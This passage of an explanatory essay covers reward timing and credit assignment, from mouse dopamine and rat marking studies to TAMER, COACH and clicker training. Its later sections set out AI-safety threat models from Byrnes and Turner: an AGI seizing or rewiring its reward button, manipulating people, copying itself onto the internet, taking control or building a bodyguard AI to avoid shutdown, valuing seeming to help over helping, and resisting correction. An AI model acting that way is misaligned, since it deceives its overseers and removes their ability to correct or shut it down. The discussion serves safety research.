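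Mice that got extra water without warning licked less after odour A, even though water was still just as likely to follow that odour. Mice whose extra water came after odour C licked after odour A as much as before. Dopamine responses to odour A shrank a lot in the first group and only a little in the second.

This is a problem for theories that look back from rewards. In both groups, odour A came before half of all the rewards. Under these theories, it had become an equally poor explanation for them, so responses to it should have fallen equally.

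Temporal-difference learning can explain the result if the learner also gives a value to waiting. Before training with extra water, waiting might be worth, say, 0.1, and odour A might raise the expected reward to 0.7, an error of about 0.6. If water may arrive at any moment without warning, waiting might be worth 0.4, and odour A then produces an error of only 0.3. When odour C announces the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing knows that water is still at least a few seconds away, so discounting keeps the value of waiting lower.

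Qian and colleagues fit the data better with a model that separated early waiting, when nothing is due, from late waiting, when the next trial could start at any time. A model that treated all waiting as one unchanging situation needed implausibly steep discounting to match the data. The mice's behaviour supported the distinction. After a smell that meant no water, mice in the group with unannounced rewards stopped licking and then gradually started again. Small neural networks that learned from prediction errors developed a similar distinction without being designed to.

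A defender of ANCCR could reply that the mice didn't fully distinguish the two smells. If odour C seemed similar to odour A, water after C would have counted partly as water after A. This reply has some merit, since Qian's own networks treated the two smells almost identically. But if defenders can cite resemblance whenever cues fail to compete, the theory is hard to test unless somebody measures the resemblance separately.

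### Can a reward erase a memory?

In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reported a test that they think temporal-difference theories fail. It starts from the familiar fact that an animal stops responding to a tone that no longer leads to a reward. The animal starts responding again very quickly when the rewards return, so some of what it learned must have survived.

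ANCCR explains this easily. The learner can check whether the tone came before a reward only when a reward arrives, so the backward memory stays intact when rewards stop altogether. Only rewards that arrive without the tone can erase it.

Jeong and colleagues taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without rewards, until they stopped licking. A second group also heard A without rewards, but with rewarded B tones mixed in. The researchers then stopped rewarding B too, before rewarding both tones half the time again. The first group resumed licking to A within a few trials. The second group relearned about as slowly as they had first learned, and 40 per cent of them never licked to A again.

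Most rival theories hold that animals keep the old memory by treating the unrewarded tones as part of a new situation. One such model could explain the results from both groups, so the researchers tested a third. Like the first group, these mice heard only unrewarded A tones for five days, and they got rewarded B tones on later days. They were also slow to relearn A, which shouldn't have happened if they had already separated the old memory from the new situation during the first five days. In another experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of reward after tone B protected the memory of A.

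This is strong evidence for something like backward learning, because the missing rewards and the later rewards were days apart. The type of neural network that matched Qian's results failed to reproduce even the difference between the first two groups. But the work comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, which also developed ANCCR and ran Burke's experiments, and other groups have not yet tested it in the same way.

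The conflict with Qian and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. In their experiment, odour A still led to water, so each rewarded A trial could undo any weakening caused by the other rewards. Jeong's mice got no rewards after A during that phase. It is only a guess so far, but the brain may both store backward memories and compute forward prediction errors, in which case each side could be right about its own best experiment.

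The difference would matter to a designer who wanted the robot to stop valuing the button. Under temporal-difference learning, he could press it without giving a reward until its value disappeared. If ANCCR is right, that would hide the association without removing it, and the first real reward might bring it back. To erase it, he would have to give rewards when nobody had reached for the button, for example by having a hidden program deliver them.

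### Spacing out the robot's rewards

A designer may want to give fewer rewards to save the operator's time. Suppose a robot normally does one good deed a minute and gets a reward for each. The operator could have the robot do one good deed every ten minutes and reward each one, or he could let it continue doing one a minute and reward one in ten. The theories disagree about how long the robot would then need to learn.

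| Theory | One deed every ten minutes, all rewarded | One deed a minute, one in ten rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning with a fixed learning rate | About ten times as long | No longer, but the value settles at a tenth |
| Gallistel and Gibbon's ratio | No longer | About ten times as long |
| ANCCR | No longer | No longer, but the robot expects a tenth of the reward per deed |

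The results from Burke's mice support the bottom row, within limits. The rule did not hold for gaps of an hour, and the mice given partial rewards responded weakly. The mice also tracked sugar water and chocolate milk separately, which a robot might not do with its own rewards. If the robot's reward is a single number, a frequent small reward for keeping its battery charged could reduce how much it learns from each rare reward for helping.

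The spacing of rewards might also change which thought gets the credit, if traces do last longer when rewards are rare. Suppose the time constant is a tenth of the time between rewards (an invented figure). With rewards 20 seconds apart, the time constant is two seconds, and helping, which ended two seconds before the reward, has 37 per cent as much trace as the button. With rewards ten minutes apart, the time constant is a minute, and helping has 97 per cent as much. But the robot's thoughts from a minute before the reward now have 37 per cent as much trace as the button, and most of those thoughts will have had nothing to do with the old man.

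## Bringing an earlier thought back at the moment of reward

The person works out after an hour that a confusing remark was a compliment, and Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that the resulting reward "arose purely by thinking". The remembered remark is part of the thought that brings the reward, so it is active at the right moment and gets credit without a trace that lasts an hour. The learning rule works the same way whether a concept's activity comes from the senses or from memory.

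When a person recalls a remark at the moment of reward, their current understanding of it gains value, while their original puzzled thought, something like "what an odd thing to say", does not. This is an improvement if the later understanding is better, but if someone misremembers an event, the mistaken version gains the value.

Byrnes mentions in passing, as a complication in his story about the punch in the back, that the brain also assigns credit when the person recalls the event later. If so, the street, the stranger and the television show could gain or lose more value when the person tells friends about the punch.

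### Surprising a rat just after it chooses

In 1979, Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas let rats choose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. As soon as a rat chose, an experimenter picked it up and put it in a box or its home cage for 60 seconds. The experimenter then carried it to the start of the maze, where it found food if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned very well, although some of Grice's rats had failed with a delay of ten seconds.

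*Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984), a thesis that Lieberman supervised, describes experiments in which rats learned despite a two-minute delay before reward if the experimenter handled them straight after their choice. They did better if two seconds of light or white noise followed the choice instead. Rats that experienced none of these events didn't learn.

Lieberman and his colleagues proposed that any striking, unexpected event makes a rat search its memory for the cause. The rat finds the choice it has just made, and the extra attention "marks" that choice, making it easier to recall. When food arrives two minutes later, the rat searches again and finds the marked choice. It may find other things too, but only the choice is regularly followed by food.

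The marker came after both right and wrong choices, so it couldn't have worked as an early reward for the right one. Greater alertness alone doesn't explain the benefit either, because rats that got the marker 30 seconds after the choice learned more slowly, though they should have been at least as alert when the food came.

Thomas and others reported in 1983 that noise just before the choice helped as much as noise just after it. This fits the explanation less well, because a backward search started before the choice would have found whatever the rat was doing earlier, not the choice itself. They concluded that a surprise also draws attention to what comes next. To test whether attention explained the whole effect, they painted both arms grey and left the black and white cues only on the doors. Rats marked after going through a door still learned, even though they had no useful colour left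 to look at.

The marking effect isn't always easy to get. Edgar looked for it in pigeons that pecked at red and green lights, and found no effect in eight experiments. It appeared clearly in his last three, in which no signal announced the start of a trial. He suggests that in some of the earlier experiments, the coloured lights coming on had already caught the birds' attention as well as a marker could. Grindle (2005), in *Human learning when reinforcement is delayed*, found marking more reliable with children in applied settings than with adults in the laboratory.

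A trace that fades over a second could not last two minutes, however much a marker strengthened it, so the rats must have used something longer-lasting. But the memory search is inferred from what the rats learned and was not observed directly.

The marker doesn't have to indicate whether an action was good or bad, which might appeal to a designer. A program could sound a chime after everything the household robot does and leave the operator to judge each action in the evening.

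### Watching the past come back

As a rat runs along a track, neurons called place cells fire one after another in its hippocampus, each at its own spot on the track. When the rat pauses, the same cells often fire again in a rapid burst, sometimes in reverse order. Neuroscientists call this replay. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, experimenters increased the reward at one end of a familiar track, and reverse replay there rose from about once in five minutes to once in 80 seconds. *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* reports that people showed much more reverse replay of a sequence of objects after it had led to reward. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, people's brain signals just after an outcome represented the situation they had just left.

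Replaying a sequence in reverse order would suit bootstrapping. When the robot had no lasting traces, its first reward gave the button a value of 0.5 and added nothing to the smile or helping. If the robot then replayed the sequence backwards once in memory, the smile would gain 0.25 from the button, and helping would gain 0.125 from the smile. Without replay, helping needed three real rewards to reach that value.

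Replay after a reward might accompany learning without causing it. It is also unclear what triggers the replay. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* points out that most studies don't separate a large reward from a surprising one.

An experiment on sleeping mice gives better evidence that a reactivated thought can be credited with a reward. In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* (2015), De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues picked out one place cell in each of five mice and found the spot where it fired. While the mouse slept, a computer stimulated a reward pathway two milliseconds after each spike from that cell. After an hour of this, the mice woke and spent four to five times as long in that spot as before. Stimulation that the mice didn't find rewarding had no such effect. The sight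 and smell of the place can't have been credited with the reward, because the mice weren't there. But five mice is a small sample, and the researchers didn't analyse the data blind. The mice also got more than 500 bursts of stimulation in the hour, rather than one reward for one memory.

In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) rewarded six awake rats when their hippocampus represented the far end of one arm of a maze while they stayed near its centre. That representation became about twice as common as in sessions when the rats earned rewards by turning their heads. It usually jumped to the far end without passing through the places in between. Rewards can therefore make an animal think of a place more often while it stays somewhere else.

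### Telling people what an outcome is for

An experimenter can tell human participants which action an outcome belongs to. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning* (Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues, 2024), 20 people chose repeatedly between two abstract shapes. Each choice led to one of two gift cards, with probabilities that drifted over time. In some blocks, people read on a screen that the outcomes belonged to "Your latest choice", and in others to "Your previous choice". In the "Your previous choice" blocks, they had to make another choice before they saw the result of the first.

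The participants' later choices showed that they used the instruction to link most gift cards to the right shape, though less precisely when the card belonged to the earlier choice. The same sequence of choices and outcomes therefore led to different learning depending on a one-line instruction.

Brain scans gave some support to the idea that people bring the responsible choice back to mind. When the outcome belonged to the latest choice, activity in the hippocampus and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, showed which shape the person had chosen. The same test found nothing significant anywhere in the brain when the outcome belonged to the earlier choice. But in a further analysis, the more clearly a region at the front of the brain held the earlier choice during the interruption, the more clearly that choice reappeared in the other two regions when its outcome arrived.

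The participants were learning which shape led to which card, and each card's value changed at random from trial to trial. Witkowski and colleagues found no sign that participants relied on a stored value for each shape. In Byrnes's terms, the instruction changed the world-model but may have left value unchanged, as reading about cocaine did for him.

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a study in which people learned several sequences of items and then found out that one of them led to reward. After a rest, they also preferred other sequences with the same ending, though these had brought no reward since. The researchers who ran the study thought replay during the rest had spread the value to these sequences. But a computer model in which memories merely call up other memories from a similar context produced the same preference.

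### Programs that reach back

Machine-learning researchers built programs with a similar ability in 2018 and 2019. The closest to recall is temporal value transport, which Chia-Chun Hung and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019). In one of their tasks, a simulated agent can look for a coloured square in a room, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples, and finally has to pick the square of the same colour. Finding the first square earns nothing at the time. The program works as follows:

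1. The agent stores a summary of each moment in a memory.
2. When it has to decide something, it searches the memory. Each search has a strength, and a set of weights w shows how much it drew on each past moment.
3. After the episode, the program picks out the searches whose strength passed a threshold.
4. For each one, it takes the value V that the agent expected just after the search and adds part of it to the reward at the remembered moments: r(then) ← r(then) + c · w · V(after recall), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.
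5. The agent learns from the altered rewards in the usual way.

If c is 0.9, the value after recall is 1 and the search put a weight of 0.8 on the moment when the agent saw the square, that moment gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. The moments with apples in between get almost no extra reward.

Unlike the compliment, the program rewards the original moment, including whatever else was going on at the time. If the robot was thinking about the camera while it helped, the thought "the camera is on me" would be rewarded too, even if the robot had forgotten the camera by evening.

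Return decomposition does not require explicit recall. In *RUDDER* (2018), Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a network to predict an episode's total reward from the episode so far. They then replaced the late reward with a reward at each step equal to the change in the prediction.

Suppose the robot helps on half of all days, the operator happens to watch on half of all days, and a reward of 1 comes in the evening if both happened. In the morning the network predicts 0.25. If the robot helps and then finds out that the operator was watching, the prediction rises first to 0.5 and then to 1, so helping gets 0.25 of credit and being watched gets 0.5. If the robot finds out about the operator before it helps, these amounts are swapped. The method handles the delay, but which event gets more credit still depends on the order in which the robot learns of them.

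Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), used a backward probability, as ANCCR does. Their program compares how often the learner takes an action with how often it turns out to have taken that action when a given outcome follows:

ratio = P(action given outcome) / P(action)

If the robot helped on half of all occasions but on 90 per cent of those that ended in a smile, the ratio is 1.8. If it helped on half of those that ended with the doorbell ringing, the ratio for the doorbell is 1, so helping made no difference to the doorbell and gets no credit for it.

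Researchers later studied this problem in language models. The company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with a method that gives every part of an answer the same credit for the final result. *VinePPO*, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, instead credits each step with the change in how often the model succeeds. It measures this by having the model finish the solution several times from points partway through. *RUDDER* does the same subtraction, but with a network's predictions instead of trial runs. *Latent Reward* (2025), by Yun Qu and colleagues, also uses a predicting network, but first scores each step on several aspects of the task with code written by a language model. *VinePPO* depends on being able to restart from the middle of a solution, which is easy with text, but a household robot could replay its morning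 only in a simulation.

### "This reward is for helping her this morning"

Suppose the robot helped the old man's wife down the stairs at nine in the morning. That evening the designer says, "This reward is for helping her this morning", and presses the button. The robot remembers helping her, but it is also thinking that someone is praising it.

The memory gets most of the credit only if it is more active than everything else in the thought combined. The praise tends to be more active because the robot is hearing it now. If the memory has an activity of 0.6 and the praise 0.9, the memory gets 40 per cent of the credit. It would probably help if the designer asked the robot to describe what happened on the stairs and gave the reward in the middle of the description, as long as the robot pictures the woman rather than the impression its answer is making.

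The reward also has to come as a surprise while the memory is active. After a few weeks, the words "This reward is for" will predict the reward. The prediction error will then occur at those words, before the robot has heard which deed the designer means, and little or no error will remain by the time it remembers the stairs. The designer should instead name the deed first. He should also talk about past deeds on many evenings without giving any reward, so that the conversation doesn't predict the reward either.

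Praise and memory must sometimes occur separately, too. The designer could praise the robot without rewarding it and, on other evenings, silently show it a video of the stairs and then reward it. Praise would gradually lose its value, as the voice saying "well done" did when half the rewards came in silence. The thought "he approves of what I did" is harder to separate out because it may also occur during the video. If the robot has anything like the human drive for approval, that thought will itself produce some reward.

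Finally, the value has to carry over from the memory to new plans. The plan to help her tomorrow shares the concept "she is being helped" with the memory, so it should become more attractive. But the plan to sit and think back on this morning shares even more with it. Coulter's rats were rewarded for thinking of a place, and they learned to think of it more often without going there. The robot could likewise learn to reminisce about the stairs, at least until it had done so without reward often enough for reminiscing to lose value.

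## Choosing the moment of reward from outside

A designer who can't tell what the robot is remembering can still choose when the reward arrives. He watches what the robot does and sends the reward when he approves. What the robot comes to value depends a great deal on whether it can predict the reward.

### A button in plain view

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes examines a plan that he thinks is terrible but that people will be tempted to try. Programmers connect the reward function of a brain-like AGI to a button on a wall, and give the AGI a video feed so it can see them press it. Byrnes expects the AGI to end up wanting them to press the button, much as a person wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. The press is easy to notice and comes immediately before every reward, so the AGI can learn to value it much more easily than an abstract concept such as being helpful.

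He attaches some conditions. The AGI has to experience a few presses, because just hearing about the button would not change its values. It should already understand the world well when the presses begin. Any other reward, such as one for satisfying curiosity, has to be much smaller than the button's. To be safe, the programmers could switch off the other rewards and reset all learned values to zero beforehand. They should also keep their promises about when they will press the button, so that the AGI trusts them.

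Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, needed millions of rewards, but after one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can book another table and work out which bus to take there.

Once the AGI wants the button pressed, the delay between a deed and its reward hardly matters. Suppose a programmer gives the AGI $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, to check for crimes and other tricks. No eligibility trace needs to last that year, because the thought of the press already has value and makes a plan that leads to it attractive from the start. When a reader asked how this fits with animal training, Byrnes replied that a dog that understood English would try to walk on its hind legs if someone promised it a treat. Trainers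 have to reward one small step at a time because dogs don't understand English.

The drawback is that the AGI cares about the work only as a way to get the button pressed. This fits the earlier equation for means and ends, in which the work gains almost no value of its own if the AGI thinks vividly of the button while working.

Another reader doubted that the desire would stay so simple. Human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want to find a better one, so an AGI might try to remove its desire for the button or extend it in some strange way. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because they have many other desires, but this AGI would have none. If it began to want other red buttons, it would soon lose interest because pressing them would bring no reward. This reply assumes that the AGI keeps learning and that good security stops it from rewiring its own reward.

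A third reader asked whether the AGI would also value things that come before the button press, such as a person walking towards the button. It probably would, because bootstrapping passes value back to those earlier events.

An AGI that can outwit its programmers has better ways to get the reward button pressed than working for them. It could seize the button, brainwash people into pressing it or build more buttons. Byrnes thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity to stop anyone from interfering. He can't say which plan it would choose, because it is hard to predict how learned values extend to new situations.

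Byrnes also quotes a more elaborate scheme from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The operators give the AI secret numbers, one at a time, which it values for their own sake and can't obtain by tampering with itself. Each number provides 99 per cent of the satisfaction the AI has yet to gain. Suppose the AI has at least a 2 per cent chance of losing the next number if it rebels, and less than a 1 per cent chance if it cooperates. If a successful rebellion brought total satisfaction, worth 1, and a failed one brought nothing, rebelling would be worth at most 0.98. The next number alone would make cooperating worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801.

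The margin is small, and Bostrom warns that the AI might not trust its operators to deliver the reward. Byrnes adds that the scheme requires giving an AI a chosen final goal, which nobody can simply do. The AGI could still learn to want the secret numbers, but he considers them only slightly better than a button on a wall.

### Reward without warning

The designer could hide the button instead. *Self-dialogue* describes a way to do this. The AGI writes an email and presses "send". Sometimes the program then pauses the AGI while people read and score the email. When the AGI resumes, the reward goes straight to its learning algorithm. For the AGI, no time has passed since it sent the email, and it has seen neither a hand near a button nor anybody's face. The optimist in the dialogue expects that sending a good email would simply feel satisfying, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

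Pausing the household robot would remove the smile and the button from its sequence. If the program pauses the robot as H (help) ends and the reward arrives when it restarts, H gains 0.5 from the first reward, even with λ at 0. The robot may notice afterwards that the kitchen clock has jumped, but by then the credit has gone to H. The operator would have to make sure that the old man was standing safely before pausing the robot.

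Hiding the button removes only what used to come between helping and the reward, and doesn't separate helping from whatever else the robot was thinking at the time.

*Self-dialogue* gives a human example of hidden reward. An experimenter secretly puts a device into a man's brain, watches him through a one-way mirror and triggers a reward whenever he looks at wispy clouds. He comes to like looking at them. If the experimenter then steps out and explains the device, the man doesn't immediately lose interest in clouds or try to grab the controls. The pessimist accepts this but points out that liking to look at wispy clouds is different from wanting the sky to have them. Similarly, the robot might come to like helping the old man without caring whether he gets help when the robot isn't there.

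### The operator's mistakes

Whether or not the robot can see the button, the reward depends on the operator's opinion of what it did. Suppose that "the person is being helped" and "the operator will think I helped" each have a value of 0.5, so together they predict a reward of 1. If the operator overlooks a good deed, the robot expects 0.5 and gets nothing, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the thought of helping loses 0.05 in value. If he later rewards something that only looked like help, the robot expects 0.5 and gets 1, so the thought of his opinion gains 0.05.

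| Mistakes of each kind | Value of helping | Value of the operator's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The figures assume that the mistakes come in pairs, and they ignore small corrections in between. A more careful operator would only slow the process down. Helping could keep some of its value if the robot were bad at predicting the operator's opinion, but a more intelligent robot would predict it better. Varying the training situations is useful only if the operator can base the reward on whether the robot actually helped, even when that differs from whether it appeared to help.

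The optimist in *Self-dialogue* agrees that an AGI would form a concept like "how people would evaluate this", but thinks the concept could be harmless. The AGI might value a good result from the evaluation procedure as it exists today, or a good result from whatever the procedure becomes after the AGI has tampered with it. Both concepts predict the reward equally well until the AGI tampers, and an AGI that values only the first has no reason to tamper. It might even refuse to monitor a signal that came half a second before each reward because it knows it would get hooked, just as a person might refuse to try a drug.

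The pessimist replies that there may be no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, since flattery can gradually become manipulation, and manipulation can become mind control. An AGI also has to break some rules to learn what they are, and people won't notice every violation. The reward therefore punishes only the violations people notice, and the AGI learns to dislike those rather than rule-breaking in general. This can happen without the AGI thinking about getting caught, as long as it dislikes the kinds of misbehaviour that happen to be visible.

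A reward that depends only on behaviour also doesn't distinguish between motives. The AGI gets the same reward for saying something because it believes it as for saying the same thing when it is only 95 per cent sure, and then only 90 per cent, so nothing ensures that the honest motive keeps its value.

The programmers could set a trap by leaving what looks like an opportunity for the AGI to copy itself onto the internet, then punishing it if it tries. The pessimist expects the AGI to learn that this kind of escape is bad, but to conclude nothing about escapes that nobody would detect. The two kinds of escape may look alike, but to the AGI they would seem as different as tofu and feta do to people.

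Byrnes sides with the pessimist. He expects an AGI trained this way to want to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gain money and power and help the original pursue its goals. Given the learning rule, value does tend to move from doing well to seeming to do well. The argument that the AGI would then plan an escape is weaker, because that depends on what else it values and how far ahead it plans.

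### Allowing for slow reactions

Pausing the learner also allows for the time people take to react. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found another way to handle this delay for programs that learn while somebody watches. Their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), lets a trainer send positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing buttons, without knowing how to program.

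TAMER learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action in each situation. It repeats these steps:

1. The program checks whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last time step.
2. If so, it subtracts the signal it predicted from the one it received, and uses the difference to correct its predictions.
3. It takes the action that it predicts the trainer will approve of most.

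The program learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. It also doesn't add up future approval. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the program can treat the signal as a direct label for recent behaviour. In the terms used earlier, the discount factor is zero and there is no bootstrapping.

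In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can respond to one particular action if the program acts only once every several seconds, but not if it acts several times a second. For faster tasks, the program has to divide each signal among several recent time steps. Suppose step i lasts from time sᵢ to time eᵢ and the signal arrives at time t. The share of the signal that goes to step i is

cᵢ = ∫ f(u) du, from u = t − eᵢ to u = t − sᵢ

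where u is the trainer's delay and f(u) describes how likely each delay is. In other words, each step's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it.

Suppose the operator's delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. The robot makes three half-second movements, and the signal arrives as the last one ends.

| Movement | Possible delay | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
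| Reaching for the man's arm | 1.0 to 1.5 seconds | 0.2 |
| Taking his weight | 0.5 to 1.0 seconds | 0.5 |
| Letting go | 0 to 0.5 seconds | 0.3 |

Let Hᵢ be the approval that the program predicts for movement i, and h the signal it receives. If each movement has its own prediction, the correction is

ΔHᵢ = α · cᵢ · (h − Σ cⱼHⱼ)

where the sum runs over all three movements. If every prediction starts at zero, the signal is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, reaching gains 0.02, taking the man's weight gains 0.05 and letting go gains 0.03. A steadily fading trace would have given letting go the most credit. The program gets the order right because it takes into account that nobody reacts instantly.

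COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses eligibility traces instead. It goes back a fixed interval to allow for the trainer's reaction time, then credits the actions before that point, with less credit for earlier ones. People praise a beginner for things they would ignore in an expert, so COACH treats the trainer's signal as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the learner's current behaviour, rather than as a fixed label for the action. Knox and Stone had also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves.

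Language model training mostly avoids the problem of reaction time, because people compare finished answers and can take as long as they like. Reaction time still matters when people rate a game or a robot as they watch. Pref-GUIDE, a method published in 2025, turns these live ratings into comparisons between moments close together, so it matters less if a trainer's standards drift during a session.

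These programs can't come to value the trainer's button if they don't represent it. A program that learns Tetris this way receives information about the blocks but not about the person watching. A brain-like AGI would know a lot about that person, so the thought of "impressing the operator" could receive some of the credit even if the AGI divided the reward signal correctly.

### A click in place of food

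Animal trainers who reward with food face a longer delay. In clicker training, as Knox and Stone describe it, the trainer first links a clicking sound with reward and then uses the sound itself as a reward. The trainer can click at the exact moment a dog lifts its paw.

Suppose the click has a value of 0.9, lifting a paw has none, and the food brings a reward of 1. With γ at 1, the click produces an error of 0.9 while "lifting my paw" is still active, and the food then produces an error of only 0.1. Most of the learning therefore happens at the click, before the dog turns towards the food.

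In three controlled comparisons, animals learned no faster with a clicker than with food alone, although the arithmetic suggests that they should. Williams and colleagues (2004) taught horses a simple task and found no difference in how many trials they needed or in how long they kept performing after the rewards stopped. Smith and Davis (2008) found that a clicker didn't help basenji dogs learn faster, although the clicker-trained dogs persisted for longer without food. Chiandetti and colleagues (2016) compared a clicker, a spoken word and food alone in 51 dogs and found no difference.

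These results don't rule out that a click can carry credit. If the food always follows within a second or two, a trace may cover the delay without the click. A better test would delay the food. Grice's rats faced such a delay, and the matching box colour that helped them may have worked like a click. The studies of dogs and horses do suggest that very precise timing matters little for simple tasks with prompt rewards.

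A click would create a new problem for the robot's designer because it would add another noticeable event between the deed and the reward. A robot that came to like the sound could pick up the clicker and make the sound itself, which a dog can't easily do.

### Wanting the reward itself

Even if the robot never sees a button or hears a click, it may form the concept "I am getting reward". Researchers call it wireheading when a learner triggers its own reward signal directly. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. They kept pressing until they collapsed, sometimes for 24 hours without eating or drinking. A program could do the equivalent by changing the reward value stored in its memory.

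Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. A learner with the weak drive would like more reward, all else being equal, while one with the strong drive would do anything to get it. He thinks almost all people have the weak drive, in the rough sense that they like to feel good, but few have the strong one.

Byrnes considers the strong drive easy to avoid, because something other than reward only has to gain positive value at least once. That standard seems too low. A learner that valued reward at 0.94 and helping at 0.06 would not do literally anything for reward, but it would seldom choose helping over reward. The weak drive is harder to prevent, though Byrnes thinks the timing of reward might keep it small.

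Timing might help because the feeling of reward comes after the signal at first. When the robot gets its first reward, the thought "this feels good" isn't active yet, so it gets no credit. After a few rewards, the robot begins to expect the feeling, and the thought "I'm about to feel good" comes before the signal, so it can gain value.

By then, other thoughts may already have received most of the credit. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", because whatever predicts the reward first removes the error that would have raised the value of other concepts. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. With λ at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the button had a value of 0.875 after three rewards. If the thought of feeling good is also active at full strength on the fourth occasion, the error is only 0.125, so each thought gains about 0.06. If both had been active from the beginning, each would have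 reached a value of 0.5.

This protection is weaker when the operator announces rewards. Suppose he promises the robot a reward for a new chore, such as washing up, and delivers it without using the button. The robot looks forward to feeling good while it washes the dishes. Only that thought predicts the reward so far, so the error is 0.94 and both thoughts gain 0.47. Washing up now has a value of 0.47, and the thought of feeling good has a value of 0.53. If the reward had been a surprise, washing up would have received the whole gain of 0.5. So a designer who wants to keep the weak drive small has a reason to give rewards without notice, at least until other thoughts predict them.

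It also matters which feeling a thought refers to. *Self-dialogue* gives the example of a massage chair. The pleasant sensation in the person's back lasts a long time and is easy to notice, so it probably gets most of the credit for the reward, and the chair gets little. A person who would happily swap the chair for a device that produced the same sensation therefore wants the sensation, which is different from reward.

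The pessimist in *Self-dialogue* at first thinks that unlimited training would make a learner want only reward, because its values would come to predict reward perfectly. The optimist replies with an AGI that gets the most reward by recharging batteries under certain conditions. It could simply want to recharge batteries under those conditions, and nobody could tell from its behaviour in the training situations whether it wanted that or reward. The pessimist accepts this, but both agree that if the AGI tries triggering the reward directly during training, it will get hooked on doing so.

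An AGI that wants reward wouldn't necessarily behave like a harmless drug user. Byrnes points out that if it planned to trigger its own reward, it would realise that people would shut it down and repair the fault. A better plan might be to take control of its surroundings first, or to build another AI as a bodyguard.

### Keeping a young learner away from the button

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that a learner won't necessarily come to want the reward button. A reader quotes parts of his argument under *Reward button alignment*. In Turner's example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button immediately after it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever thinking led the agent to put the rubbish away, and in time this thinking operates in many situations. The button is out of the agent's reach, so the agent never presses it during early training. By the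 time the agent is intelligent enough to understand the button, it already cares about putting rubbish away. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about something else and that less rubbish would then end up in the bin, so it leaves the button alone.

This argument concerns a longer timescale than seconds, since it depends on the agent gaining its values before it gets access to the button. Byrnes's cocaine example supports the argument, because reading about the drug didn't make him want it. Learning about the button may similarly not make an agent want to press it.

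Byrnes agrees with much of this. He says that Turner is arguing against the claim that every AGI will inevitably want the button, while Byrnes is arguing that programmers can produce that desire if they try to. Both can be right, because Turner's agent gets the reward as it finishes the task, whereas Byrnes's agent sees the button pressed just before each reward. Byrnes also thinks that an AGI would almost certainly want to protect its existing values, even if that meant getting less reward. He suspects that Turner was mostly thinking of a different kind of learner, one that strengthens successful actions without planning from a world-model.

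The kind of learner may well matter. One reader proposed a test to Turner in which an agent in a simple grid world has an easy task near its starting point. Later, elsewhere in the grid, an automatic system sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. In 99 per cent of cases the pattern correctly shows whether the agent did the task, and in the rest it is random. The reader expected an agent that simply strengthens successful behaviour to learn the task and never touch the buttons, as long as random patterns usually brought very bad rewards. He expected a sizeable fraction of planning agents to learn to set the buttons, and agents designed to explore to do so even more often. Turner replied that he would make roughly similar predictions, and that his argument concerned agents that don't reach a reward button early in training, which is harder to ensure when the agent is curious.

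A critic raised a related worry with Byrnes. A very simple agent might enjoy videos of someone pressing the button, a more intelligent one would want a real press, and a slightly more intelligent one still might notice the wire behind the wall and want to use that instead. The critic thought nobody could reliably stop this progression at the right point. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would find the videos disappointing, because no reward follows them. He also thinks an agent could value the press itself and know all about the wire, yet not want to cut into the wall. By its current values, doing so would ruin the best thing in the world and leave it no longer caring about the button. But if it connected the wires, its values would change and it would want to do so again.

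Byrnes disagrees with Turner mainly about what the agent will have learned to value by the time it can protect its values. Turner's agent cares about putting rubbish in the bin. Byrnes expects the trainer to sometimes reward the agent when it has only hidden the rubbish, so the agent will learn to care about seeming to have put it away. An agent that protects its values would then protect that one, and might resist the trainer's attempts to correct it.

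## Setting how far back credit can reach

The operator chooses when a reward arrives, and the programmers choose how far back from that moment it can change the robot's values. They can adjust the trace decay λ and the discount factor γ, or divide the robot's experience into episodes, which the program treats as self-contained. At the end of an episode, the program counts the value of whatever comes next as zero, so no credit crosses the boundary.

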